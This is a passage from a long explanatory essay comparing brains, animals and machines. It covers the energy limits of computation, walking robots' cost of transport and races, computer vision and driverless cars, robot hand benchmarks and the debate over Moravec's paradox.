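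The objection about wires is the easiest to test. In a debate that Cannell helped to fund, a commenter calculated the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. The cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so it loses roughly 0.06×10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's minimum was 10×10⁻¹⁵, more than 150 times higher. The organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and judged his model of wires probably invalid, but still found his points about design trade-offs sensible. The debate took place in forum posts, and the organiser described himself as a layman, but the cable calculation is easy to check.

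Cannell replied that he meant limits for conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should have said so. That narrower claim is more plausible, because nobody has built a practical computer that recovers this energy, and the wires in real chips use about as much energy as his model predicts. He also suggests that the brain is so slow because faster signalling would make it overheat. Energy use rises in proportion to the rate of signalling, so a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

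Physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed doubted that the brain is near Landauer's bound. Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Because the brain uses so much energy, David Wolpert presumes that selection has heavily optimised it for efficiency, but he adds that we are "basically clueless" about how it computes (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

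The two views are compatible. Natural selection can bring sodium entry within 25 per cent of the minimum for a spike, yet a spike can still use a lot of energy to send a bit, because every neuron inherits membranes, salt water and ion pumps. Engineers can use other materials, and on 8-bit arithmetic they have probably come within a factor of fifty of the brain's efficiency. They are much further behind when a machine has to hold as much memory as a brain and process one input at a time on a limited energy supply, as a robot or an animal does.

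## How well do robots now move, see and handle things compared with animals?

Two-legged robots can now outrun the fastest people over a prepared course, and computers recognise objects in photographs about as reliably as we do. Robot hands are much further behind. In public tests at the start of 2026, the best system failed about half of a set of simple tabletop jobs. Because progress is so uneven, this section covers moving, seeing and handling separately.

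### The energy cost of walking

Engineers compare walkers, like aircraft, by their cost of transport. At a steady speed it is

*c* = *P* / (*m* × *g* × *v*)

where *P* is power, *m* × *g* is weight and *v* is speed. The result has no units, so it can compare a mouse with a lorry. It is also the inverse of *η* × *L/D* in the flight calculations, which puts a Boeing 747 at about 0.15.

A 70-kilogram person walking at 1.3 metres per second burns about 300 watts of food energy. Dividing that by weight times speed gives a cost of transport of 300 / (70 × 9.8 × 1.3), or 0.34. The body needs about 100 of those watts just to stay alive, and without them the figure is 0.22. For running animals, the physiologists Taylor, Heglund and Maloiy fitted a formula in 1982 to measurements of dozens of species. It predicts that a 30-kilogram animal, about the size of a Labrador, uses 393 watts at 3 metres per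 second, which gives 0.45. The figure is lower for larger animals, and below 0.2 for a horse.

Current humanoids use more energy to move than animals do. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 31-kilogram robot that can walk or convert its legs to roll on wheels. When it walked, its cost of transport (the energy used per unit of weight and distance), measured at the battery, was between 1.0 and 1.7. That is three to five times a person's and two to four times that of an animal of its own weight. At the slowest walking speed, the battery supplied 133 watts, but the joints did only 38 watts of mechanical work. The computer, the electronics and heat in the motors took the rest. Part of that overhead stays the same at any speed, like an animal's resting metabolism, so it adds most to the energy used per metre when the robot walks slowly.

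Many robotics papers count only the work done at the joints when they calculate the energy a robot uses per unit of weight and distance, which makes their robots look more efficient. On this basis, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports 0.44 to 0.58 for a Unitree G1, a 33-kilogram humanoid, walking forwards. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 0.77 to 1.55 for a four-legged robot, depending on gait and speed. The matching figure for a person is about 0.05, roughly a quarter of the figure for all the fuel a person burns, because muscles turn only about a quarter of their fuel into work.

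| Walker | Energy counted | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 70 kg, walking | Food | 0.34 |
| Running animal, 30 kg | Food | 0.45 |
| X2-N humanoid, walking | Battery | 1.0–1.7 |
| X2-N humanoid, on wheels | Battery | 0.3–0.7 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, walking | Work at the joints | 0.44–0.58 |
| Four-legged robot | Work at the joints | 0.77–1.55 |
| Cornell Ranger (2011) | Battery | 0.19 |

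Part of the difference is in how legs push off. People get 40 to 50 per cent of their positive joint power from the ankle. Choi and colleagues found that the simulated G1 got about 5 per cent from it, or 11 per cent when they trained it to imitate human walking, and relied mostly on its hips. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that people also store energy in stretched tendons at each step and get it back at the next. Most humanoids have stiff legs and recover little of this energy, and a robot that walks with bent knees uses current just to hold itself up.

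Better training can reduce the energy robots use to walk. Choi and colleagues began by tilting gravity in the simulator by 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and then reduced the tilt to zero. In simulation, the robot then used 7 to 15 per cent less energy on level ground. The real robot used 16 per cent less when they combined the method with human motion data. Without that data the saving was 4.5 per cent, which was within the variation between trials. Each figure comes from at most six walks.

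Legged robots can beat humans on this measure if walking is all they do. According to *Zippy* (2025), a paper on a tiny walking robot, Cornell University's robot Ranger reached 0.19, lower than the figure for human walking. In 2011 Ranger walked 65 kilometres on one battery charge, but it did so on a flat indoor track with a person steering, and it couldn't climb a stair or carry a bag.

Engineers can also fit robots with wheels, which no animal has. On wheels, X2-N's cost of transport fell to between 0.3 and 0.7, about the same as a person's. In *WaveForward*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the feet of a four-legged Unitree Go2 on ordinary casters and had it skate by twisting its legs. It used 41 watt-hours on casters and 91 on foot over the same campus route. The saving depends on smooth ground of the kind people build, which animals didn't have as they evolved.

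Distance on one charge is where animals are furthest ahead. If a fraction *f* of a walker's mass is an energy store holding *e* joules per kilogram, it can travel

*d* = *f* × *e* / (*c* × *g*)

A robot with a tenth of its mass in good lithium batteries (0.9 megajoules per kilogram) can walk about 9 kilometres if it uses about 10 joules to move each kilogram of its mass one metre. A person with a tenth of their mass in fat (37 megajoules per kilogram) has enough energy to walk about 1,100 kilometres. Most of the difference comes from fat, which stores about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as the batteries, while human walking is only about 3 times as efficient as the robot's. In November 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot walked a humanoid 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai, but had to change its batteries on the way.

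### Races and rough ground

Speed has improved faster than efficiency. On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is about 57 minutes. The winner of the first such race, in 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that only 6 of that race's 21 entrants finished.

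In China's 2026 robot half marathon, about 40 per cent of the robots steered themselves, and people drove the others by remote control. Semafor's *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) says the winner was remote-controlled, probably because a remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. According to the more detailed Associated Press account, the title went to a self-steering robot under weighted scoring rules.

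Teams could also pick up their robots. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that Lightning had to be lifted off the road after a collision near the finish, and that a Unitree robot left on a stretcher. Lightning therefore set its record with help that would normally disqualify a human runner.

In August 2026, Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot from a Beijing research centre, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in a heat at the World Humanoid Robot Games, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The same model took 21.50 seconds to win in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), which relies on Reuters, though Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives the best 2025 time as just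 over 12 seconds. Tiangong also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). The human record is 43.03 seconds.

These robots were poor at stopping. In the heats, Tiangong and Lightning crashed into a thick mat, and Tiangong stumbled on into the crowd. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that after the final, the finalists collapsed one by one and some left on stretchers. Teams probably had little reason to work on stopping, because timing ended at the finish line. Honor had also lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres for the games.

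Sprinting robots are still slow compared with animals. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012. Pronghorn antelope have kept up about 18 metres per second for 11 kilometres over open country, while the robot Lightning averaged 7 metres per second in its half-marathon.

Rough ground is a better test of legs than smooth ground, where wheels do better. The Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) reports that the half-marathon course had more than ten types of terrain, though runners could cross all of it. Four-legged robots have done well on harder ground for some years. A Swiss team reported in 2022 that its robot ANYmal had hiked a mountain trail with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes without falling, about the time the signs suggest for people. Neither trial comes close to what a goat does on a cliff, but the gap between robots and animals on ordinary paths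 is now small.

Falls matter more once robots share space with people. Brooks advises keeping at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because its motors put a lot of energy into keeping it upright and its legs swing freely if it falls. He calculates that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times the energy, since mass grows with the cube of length. A fall releases energy in proportion to mass times height, so doubling every dimension multiplies the energy released by 16. Small humanoids that seem safe are therefore a poor guide to the safety of large ones.

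### Seeing

Object recognition was once a standard example of something animals do easily and machines cannot do. In 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that a group of students build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Computer vision was still weak 45 years later. From 2010 researchers measured it with the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counts as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. The 2011 winner was wrong on about 26 per cent of pictures.

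In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest to about 15 per cent. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4 per cent, and the organisers ended the contest in 2017. A trained person had an error rate of about 5 per cent on a sample of the same pictures. That comparison slightly favours machines, because the categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, which most people cannot tell apart.

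The network used a decades-old design called a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so it can recognise a cat in any corner. Brooks traces the idea to Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, who took it from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. The new elements in 2012 were 1.2 million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train the network on them. Aircraft had a similar history, with a good layout known for a century before there was a suitable engine, but in the network's case engineers had copied part of the design from animals.

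In January 2026, AI models could name almost anything in a photograph and still miss things that a six-year-old sees. BabyVision, a test published that month, has 388 questions on basic visual skills, such as following a tangled line or spotting a small difference between shapes, chosen so that knowledge of language would not help. The best model then available scored about 50 per cent, while adults scored about 94 per cent. Several stronger models have come out since, so the model score is out of date.

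Driverless cars provide the most demanding test outside the laboratory. In a 2025 paper, researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. The second figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and its confidence interval runs from about 40 to 99 per cent. After 127 million miles, Waymo estimated the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 per cent.

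The company produced these figures itself, but it must report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the raw numbers. The comparison with human drivers is more open to dispute because it depends on how many minor human crashes go unreported. There are too few deaths to compare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over the same distance.

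Fewer crashes do not prove that the cars see better than people. Many human crashes come from drink, speed or a glance at a phone, which are failures of attention. Waymo's cars also use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, follow detailed maps, and can ask people in a control centre for advice. They still fail in some rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and the same month a power cut in San Francisco left many of them stalled at dark traffic lights. Despite these failures, machine perception is now good enough for driving, one of the riskiest things that most people do. After half a century of work, engineers can now build machines that recognise objects.

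### Touch and contact

Brooks cites a 1979 finding that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip. Other sensors in muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman lighting a match before and after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. Before, she took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. Afterwards, she could still see the match and move her fingers, but she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match lying on the table, and took four times as long.

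The physics of gripping explains why. To hold a glass between two fingers, friction has to support its weight *W*, so each finger must press with a force of at least

*N* = *W* / (2*μ*)

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A glass of water weighing 3 newtons needs 3 newtons from each finger if *μ* is 0.5, and 6 if condensation halves it. Too little force drops the glass, and too much would crush a paper cup. Nobody can read *μ* off a photograph, so people press slightly harder than necessary and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second of feeling a slip.

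A robot also has to position its fingers accurately. If a rubber pad on a finger takes 10 newtons to compress by a millimetre, it supplies the 3 newtons when compressed by 0.3 millimetres, so a finger that stops 0.3 millimetres short of that position applies no force. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the robotics researcher Ken Goldberg (2025) says this sensitivity is why simulators give robots misleading information about handling objects. A tiny error in shape or friction produces a scene that looks right but is physically wrong.

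Simulation works much better for walking and flying than for handling objects, according to Goldberg, and this helps to explain why robot legs have improved so much faster than robot hands. A foot touches the ground in a few repetitive ways, and small errors matter less, so a robot can practise in a simulator for the equivalent of years and then walk in the real world. Handling is harder to simulate because a hand touches thousands of different objects, and its contacts keep changing between sticking and sliding.

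Robot hands are crude. Most robots still use a suction cup or the parallel gripper of the 1960s, which has two flat fingers that open and close. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

### What robot hands can do

A robot's success rate means little unless we know how similar the test was to its training and whether people could intervene. Four results from late 2025 and early 2026 differ mostly in these two ways.

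Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests simulated robots on whole household chores. Teams had 10,000 human demonstrations of 50 tasks, many of them several minutes long. In December 2025 the winning entry scored 26 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit for each goal the robot achieves. RoboChallenge's Table30 tests real robot arms on 30 shorter tabletop jobs, with ten attempts at each. Teams could train on demonstrations of the same jobs. The best model succeeded in about 43 per cent of attempts in October 2025 and about 50 per cent in January 2026.

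Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains general robot models, reports higher scores. In November 2025 it described a model that learns from demonstrations, practises on its own, with people taking over when it makes mistakes, and then learns from the results. The final version made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes with success rates above 90 per cent and no human help, though the robot had practised those particular tasks.

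The company's other test took up a challenge from Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks. Holson had proposed a robot Olympics of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as turning a sock the right way out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence trained its model on some of the tasks, using several hours of demonstrations for each. The robot opened a self-closing door, unlocked a padlock with a key and washed a greasy pan, and it succeeded in about half of its attempts overall. It could not do the hardest laundry task because its gripper would not fit inside a shirt sleeve.

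| Test | Where | Training for the same tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge, December 2025 | Simulation | 10,000 demonstrations | 26%, with partial credit |
| Table30, January 2026 | Real arms | Demonstrations | About 50% |
| Espresso, laundry, boxes, November 2025 | Real robots | Demonstrations, then practice with corrections | Above 90% |
| Holson's events, December 2025 | Real robots | Several hours of demonstrations each | About half |

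Robots now handle unfamiliar places better than they used to. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence sent robots into homes that were not in their training data and had them put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. A model trained in about 100 homes did nearly as well as one trained in the test home.

A 50 per cent success rate is poor for a household helper, and even 90 per cent is not good. At that rate, a robot has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure. Robots that do one job are much more reliable. Sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have handled over 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, about one every seven seconds. They drop one "a few times an hour", a success rate of around 99.4 per cent.

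Robots can also reach expert level at some narrow skills. In 2024 a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot beat beginners but lost every match against advanced players. Sony AI's robot Ace, described in *Nature* in 2026, won three of its five matches against elite players in 2025 and lost both of its matches against professionals. It relies on cameras around the table and does not need fingertips to handle its rigid bat. In a 2025 experiment at Johns Hopkins University, a surgical robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the body, without a person guiding its movements.

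### How soon will hands catch up?

Technology leaders including Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the method behind chatbots to give humanoids the skills of a factory worker or a butler within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg answers that robots have far less data to learn from. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view what a large model learns from. Llama 3's training data gives a similar figure, since it contained about 15 trillion tokens and someone reading 240 words a minute without sleep would take some 90,000 years to read them. When Goldberg wrote in August 2025, the largest set of data from people steering robots by remote control was on the order of one year.

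Goldberg sees problems with the other sources of robot training data. Simulation doesn't reproduce physical contact accurately enough. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing hands at work, but software can't yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough, and he doesn't expect that to change soon. He concludes that companies should first build robots that are useful at one job, using conventional engineering where learning falls short, and let them collect data as they work. Waymo's cars and Ambi's sorting robots already do this. Goldberg does expect learning to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but later than the optimists do. He made the same case in January 2026 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

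Tesla and the humanoid company Figure have said they will train their robots largely on video of people doing chores. Figure reasons that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so human skills should transfer. Brooks thinks more video won't be enough, because it leaves out force and touch. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had prepared the input in ways suited to each, and that nobody has even a standard way to record and replay touch. He calls the idea that humanoids will replace manual workers within a couple of decades "pure fantasy thinking", and expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

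His point about prepared input has weakened. Since 2020, networks with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have matched or beaten them when trained on enough pictures. Built-in structure seems to substitute for data, which makes it more valuable in robotics, where data is scarce, but not indispensable. His point about missing information is stronger, because a network can't learn from a signal that no sensor recorded.

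One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and cannot do what many factory workers do all day, such as reaching into a space they cannot see and picking out the right part. Another reader objected that experts had also thought machines could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and language models did so from text alone. But the same reader noted that there is no equivalent of the internet's text for dexterity, and that mistakes do more damage in a kitchen than in a chat window.

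Companies that train general robot models reply that they don't need 100,000 years of robot data, because their models start from networks that have already learned about objects and instructions from the internet, and robot data only has to teach movement. When Physical Intelligence tested a type of wheeled robot in unfamiliar homes, recordings from that type made up only about 2 per cent of the training examples. The company has also reported that its models begin to pick up new skills from video of people once the models have trained on enough varied robot data. Its robots turn keys using two flat fingers and wrist cameras, without touch sensors. Sight can evidently replace touch in more tasks than you would expect from Brooks's argument, though not when the fingers hide the object.

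Data collection has sped up as well. In November 2025 the American company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of real handling data, about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years. The optimists need either growth like that or proof that a small fraction of the data is enough.

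Both sides of this argument have money at stake. Brooks and Goldberg have companies that sell specialised warehouse robots, and the laboratories are raising funds by promising general ones. The laboratories also choose and score most of their own tests. We would learn more from an independent score on objects and chores that a robot has never practised than from either side's forecast. The closest results in early 2026 were 26 per cent on BEHAVIOR and 50 per cent on Table30, but the teams had trained for the tasks in both.

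## Why did machines learn to reason before they learned to move?

By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers, yet robot hands still fail at about half of a set of simple tabletop jobs. AI researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. His explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, but hardly any time to refine abstract reasoning. Many researchers repeat this explanation, but nobody has tested it properly, and critics now also dispute the contrast itself.

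### Moravec's account

In the early 1970s, AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford University connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the results were a shock. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only robots that could move ordinary chess pieces were complex and unreliable.

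Some researchers who wrote reasoning programs suspected a simpler explanation, that robotics attracted less able people. In *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reproduces, Moravec compares this suspicion to the snobbery of some theoretical physicists towards experimentalists. He rejected the explanation as more demonstrations gave the same result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, summed up the lesson as "easy things are hard". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the opposite belief, that easy things are easy, among the fallacies that have misled the field from the start.

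The book's explanation is that the large sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Reasoning is a thin layer on top that works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec considers it "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". The billion-year figure is high, since the oldest widely accepted animal fossils are about 575 million years old. It probably comes from his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which dates the first nerve cells to a billion years ago. By 1991 he was writing of hundreds of millions of years, which still makes seeing and moving thousands of times older than abstract thought.

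Moravec also measured the gap in terms of computing power. He compared the circuits of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's job. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10 trillion calculations per second, the bottom of the range Carlsmith later reached. He judged that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. For example, in arithmetic, William Shanks published 707 digits of pi in 1873 after several years of work by hand, with every digit after the 527th wrong, while a computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

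A later essay by Moravec, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, explains why people are so bad at arithmetic. We process about one digit per second using tens of billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement. If a surgeon could rewire them into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, the brain would do a trillion calculations per second, a million times more than early computers. Arithmetic is hard for us because our brains are wired for other work, so our difficulty with it is weak evidence that arithmetic itself is hard.

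If machines lagged at perception because they had too little computing power, they would catch up as computers improved, which is a more hopeful view of robots than Moravec's paradox usually suggests. Moravec expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence within fifty years.

### What the time evolution spent can tell us

In Moravec's explanation, evolution has heavily refined seeing and moving. They need not have been hard to originate, and eyes evolved separately many times, which suggests they weren't.

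Brooks, whose doubts about humanoid robots appeared in the last section, drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. He was building small mobile robots at MIT and wanted to persuade his colleagues to stop starting with abstract reasoning. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, went through the history of life and noted how long each stage had taken. Some of his dates are now out of date, but the broad proportions are right:

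| Stage, on Brooks's dates | Duration | Share of the history of life |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to first vertebrates | 2.95 billion years | 84% |
| First vertebrates to first humans | About 550 million years | 16% |
| First humans to writing | About 2.5 million years | 0.07% |
| Writing to the present | Under 5,000 years | 0.0001% |

Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Evolution had concentrated its time on this part of intelligence, so he reasoned that it must be the harder part.

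The evolutionary timeline gives little support to the inference that perception and movement are harder than reasoning because they took longer to evolve. By far the longest stage came before any animal could see or walk. If time measures difficulty, the hard part was getting from a single cell to a fish, which nobody needs to repeat to build a robot. Low oxygen may also have caused some of the delay, and the observer selection effect makes the length of steps in our own ancestry weak evidence of how hard they were.

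The same dates can support the opposite conclusion. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before any of them wrote or did algebra, so abstract thought was the hardest step if difficulty is measured by how long a trait took to appear. It is the easiest to match if difficulty is measured instead by how long selection has worked on the trait since then. Brooks used the first measure for perception and the second for reason.

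Brooks considered the rival view that symbols were the key invention, since evolution moved quickly once it had them, and that AI researchers could skip the "early morass" and start there. But in his experience, robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots whose programs connected sensors directly to movement. He also argued that symbols with no such connection to the physical world would not fit a robot's sensors and motors. One of his examples was a pair of toy cars, Tom and Jerry, which avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The cars are good evidence against planning everything in symbols, but they fit poorly with his claim about difficulty, because a task that needs only 256 gates is not hard. However, a squirrel is far more capable than a toy car, mostly because it has more refined versions of the same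 abilities.

### Erdil's refinement of the argument

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but cannot be right as it stands. Communication is a counterexample to the idea that age alone makes a skill hard to copy. Animals have signalled to each other for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people. Linguists who compared 17 languages in 2019 found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them. An ordinary home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is about 2.5 million times as fast.

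He therefore adds a second condition. A skill is hard to copy if it is old and if getting better at it greatly raised an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication, he argues, meets only the first, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. The skill came under strong selection only when human culture began to develop quickly. General reasoning is too new to have been refined much, whatever its value.

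The counterexample depends on measuring communication by bandwidth, which computers were built to provide. Communication also involves working out what a listener already knows and what a speaker means by a hint, and machines took much longer to do that. Some animal signals have also faced strong selection, since a male bird that sings badly may never breed. The second condition is sensible, but this case does not establish it.

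Erdil argues that the genome is far too small to hold the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He gives its size as about 400 megabytes, but three billion letters at two bits each come to 750. Even at the larger size, a genome that did nothing but set synapses would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them. The differences between one person's genome and another's compress to about 4 megabytes. Selection must therefore have refined the brain's layout, its learning rules and a few basic instincts.

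This conflicts with Moravec's wording. The genome is too small to hold a billion years of experience, so the brain cannot store it the way a library stores books. People instead inherit a system that quickly learns to see and move from little experience.

The argument rules out less than it seems to, though. The genome cannot list 100 trillion unrelated numbers, but a short rule can set a great many synapses if they follow a pattern. The convolutional networks that transformed computer vision work this way. Inherited wiring must also matter a great deal in animals that have no time to learn, such as foals, which stand and walk within a few hours of birth. Engineers trying to copy such an animal need to find the wiring rules as well as the learning method.

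Erdil attributes performance to computing power, data and algorithms. The largest AI models do more computation in training than a brain does in 30 years, and they see much more data than a person does. He reasons that machines would already be superhuman if the brain's algorithms were no better than theirs, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. It doesn't have them for all tasks, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions on them, which would take a person more than three hours. He expects the brain's best algorithms to be for old and valuable skills.

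Erdil acknowledges that more time for refinement helps only if better designs remain to be found. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated that selection could turn a flat patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, even if each step changed the eye by only 1 per cent. For a small animal that breeds every year, that is less than a thousandth of the time that eyes have existed. The calculation covers only the optics, not the brain's processing of the image, where there may have been much more to improve. Erdil takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as a sign that there was, but calls the evidence "not decisive". The reasoning is also partly circular, because the long refinement is supposed to explain the poor performance.

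### Why old skills look easy

People were surprised that machines learned to reason first. Moravec had suggested that people overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it. Erdil argues that natural selection leaves little difference between people in skills it has shaped heavily, and that we judge how hard a skill is by how far the best people outdo the rest. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. We therefore rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, which Erdil thinks is exactly backwards.

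If Erdil is right, a wider gap between the median person and the best one roughly indicates that evolution has refined a skill less, provided that the people have trained for the same time. Without that condition, football would look like a new skill, since professionals are far better than most adults. Erdil uses the gap to forecast which work machines will take over first.

Strong selection does not reliably make everyone alike, so a small spread between people is a doubtful sign of a skill's history. In 1992 the geneticist David Houle compared measurements from many species and found that traits close to reproductive success, such as the number of eggs an animal lays, had more inherited variation relative to their average than traits such as body size. One likely reason is that traits close to reproductive success depend on many genes, so new mutations keep disturbing them. Erdil cites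 no biological evidence on this point and presents the gap as one signal among several.

### The sampling objection

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticised both the paradox and its explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology. He objects to the popular version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. He says nobody has tested this, because a test needs a fair sample of tasks and AI researchers consider only the tasks they find interesting. A 2026 notice of the same title from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate, summarises his view that the paradox is more a statement of technologists' values than of fact.

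Narayanan sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Researchers work on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, and on the reverse, such as searching the web. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. They also say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Leaving out these two groups is enough to create a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

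This effect can reverse a correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 1,000 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people and 100 are hard only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then about +0.82. If researchers notice every task in the two small groups but only one in a hundred of the others, they see 100 tasks from each small group and 10 from each large one, and the correlation among those tasks is about −0.82.

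The sampling objection seriously weakens the popular rule, but not Moravec's original observation, which compared two particular groups of abilities. Programs did play checkers long before robots could clear a table, and researchers at the same laboratories worked on both problems. The objection doesn't refute the evolutionary explanation either, because that explanation of why seeing and moving are hard for machines can be true even if most tasks are equally hard for people and machines.

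Narayanan's second argument is that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved suddenly around 2012, when graphics chips made old ideas work. This weakens any forecast that skills which evolved long ago will stay hard for decades, and he warns against feeling safe from sudden progress in robotics. It weakens Moravec's argument less than it seems to, because he had blamed a shortage of computing power, and vision improved at roughly the scale of hardware he had specified. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained on two graphics cards that together did about 3 trillion operations per second, within a factor of about three of his 1988 figure for the whole brain. The result gives little support to Erdil's claim that evolution's algorithms were the obstacle, because it needed only more computing power and labelled pictures.

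Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired solved puzzles such as stacking blocks, where every rule was laid out in advance, but failed on real problems, which need common sense. In law or scientific research, Narayanan wrote, AI that could replace human experts was still "very much unsolved". That judgement is quickly becoming outdated in fields where a computer can check the answer. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) cites AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled researchers. Narayanan had allowed for such progress by suggesting that the real limit on reasoning is the lack of quick, accurate feedback, which is available in chess but not in legal argument.

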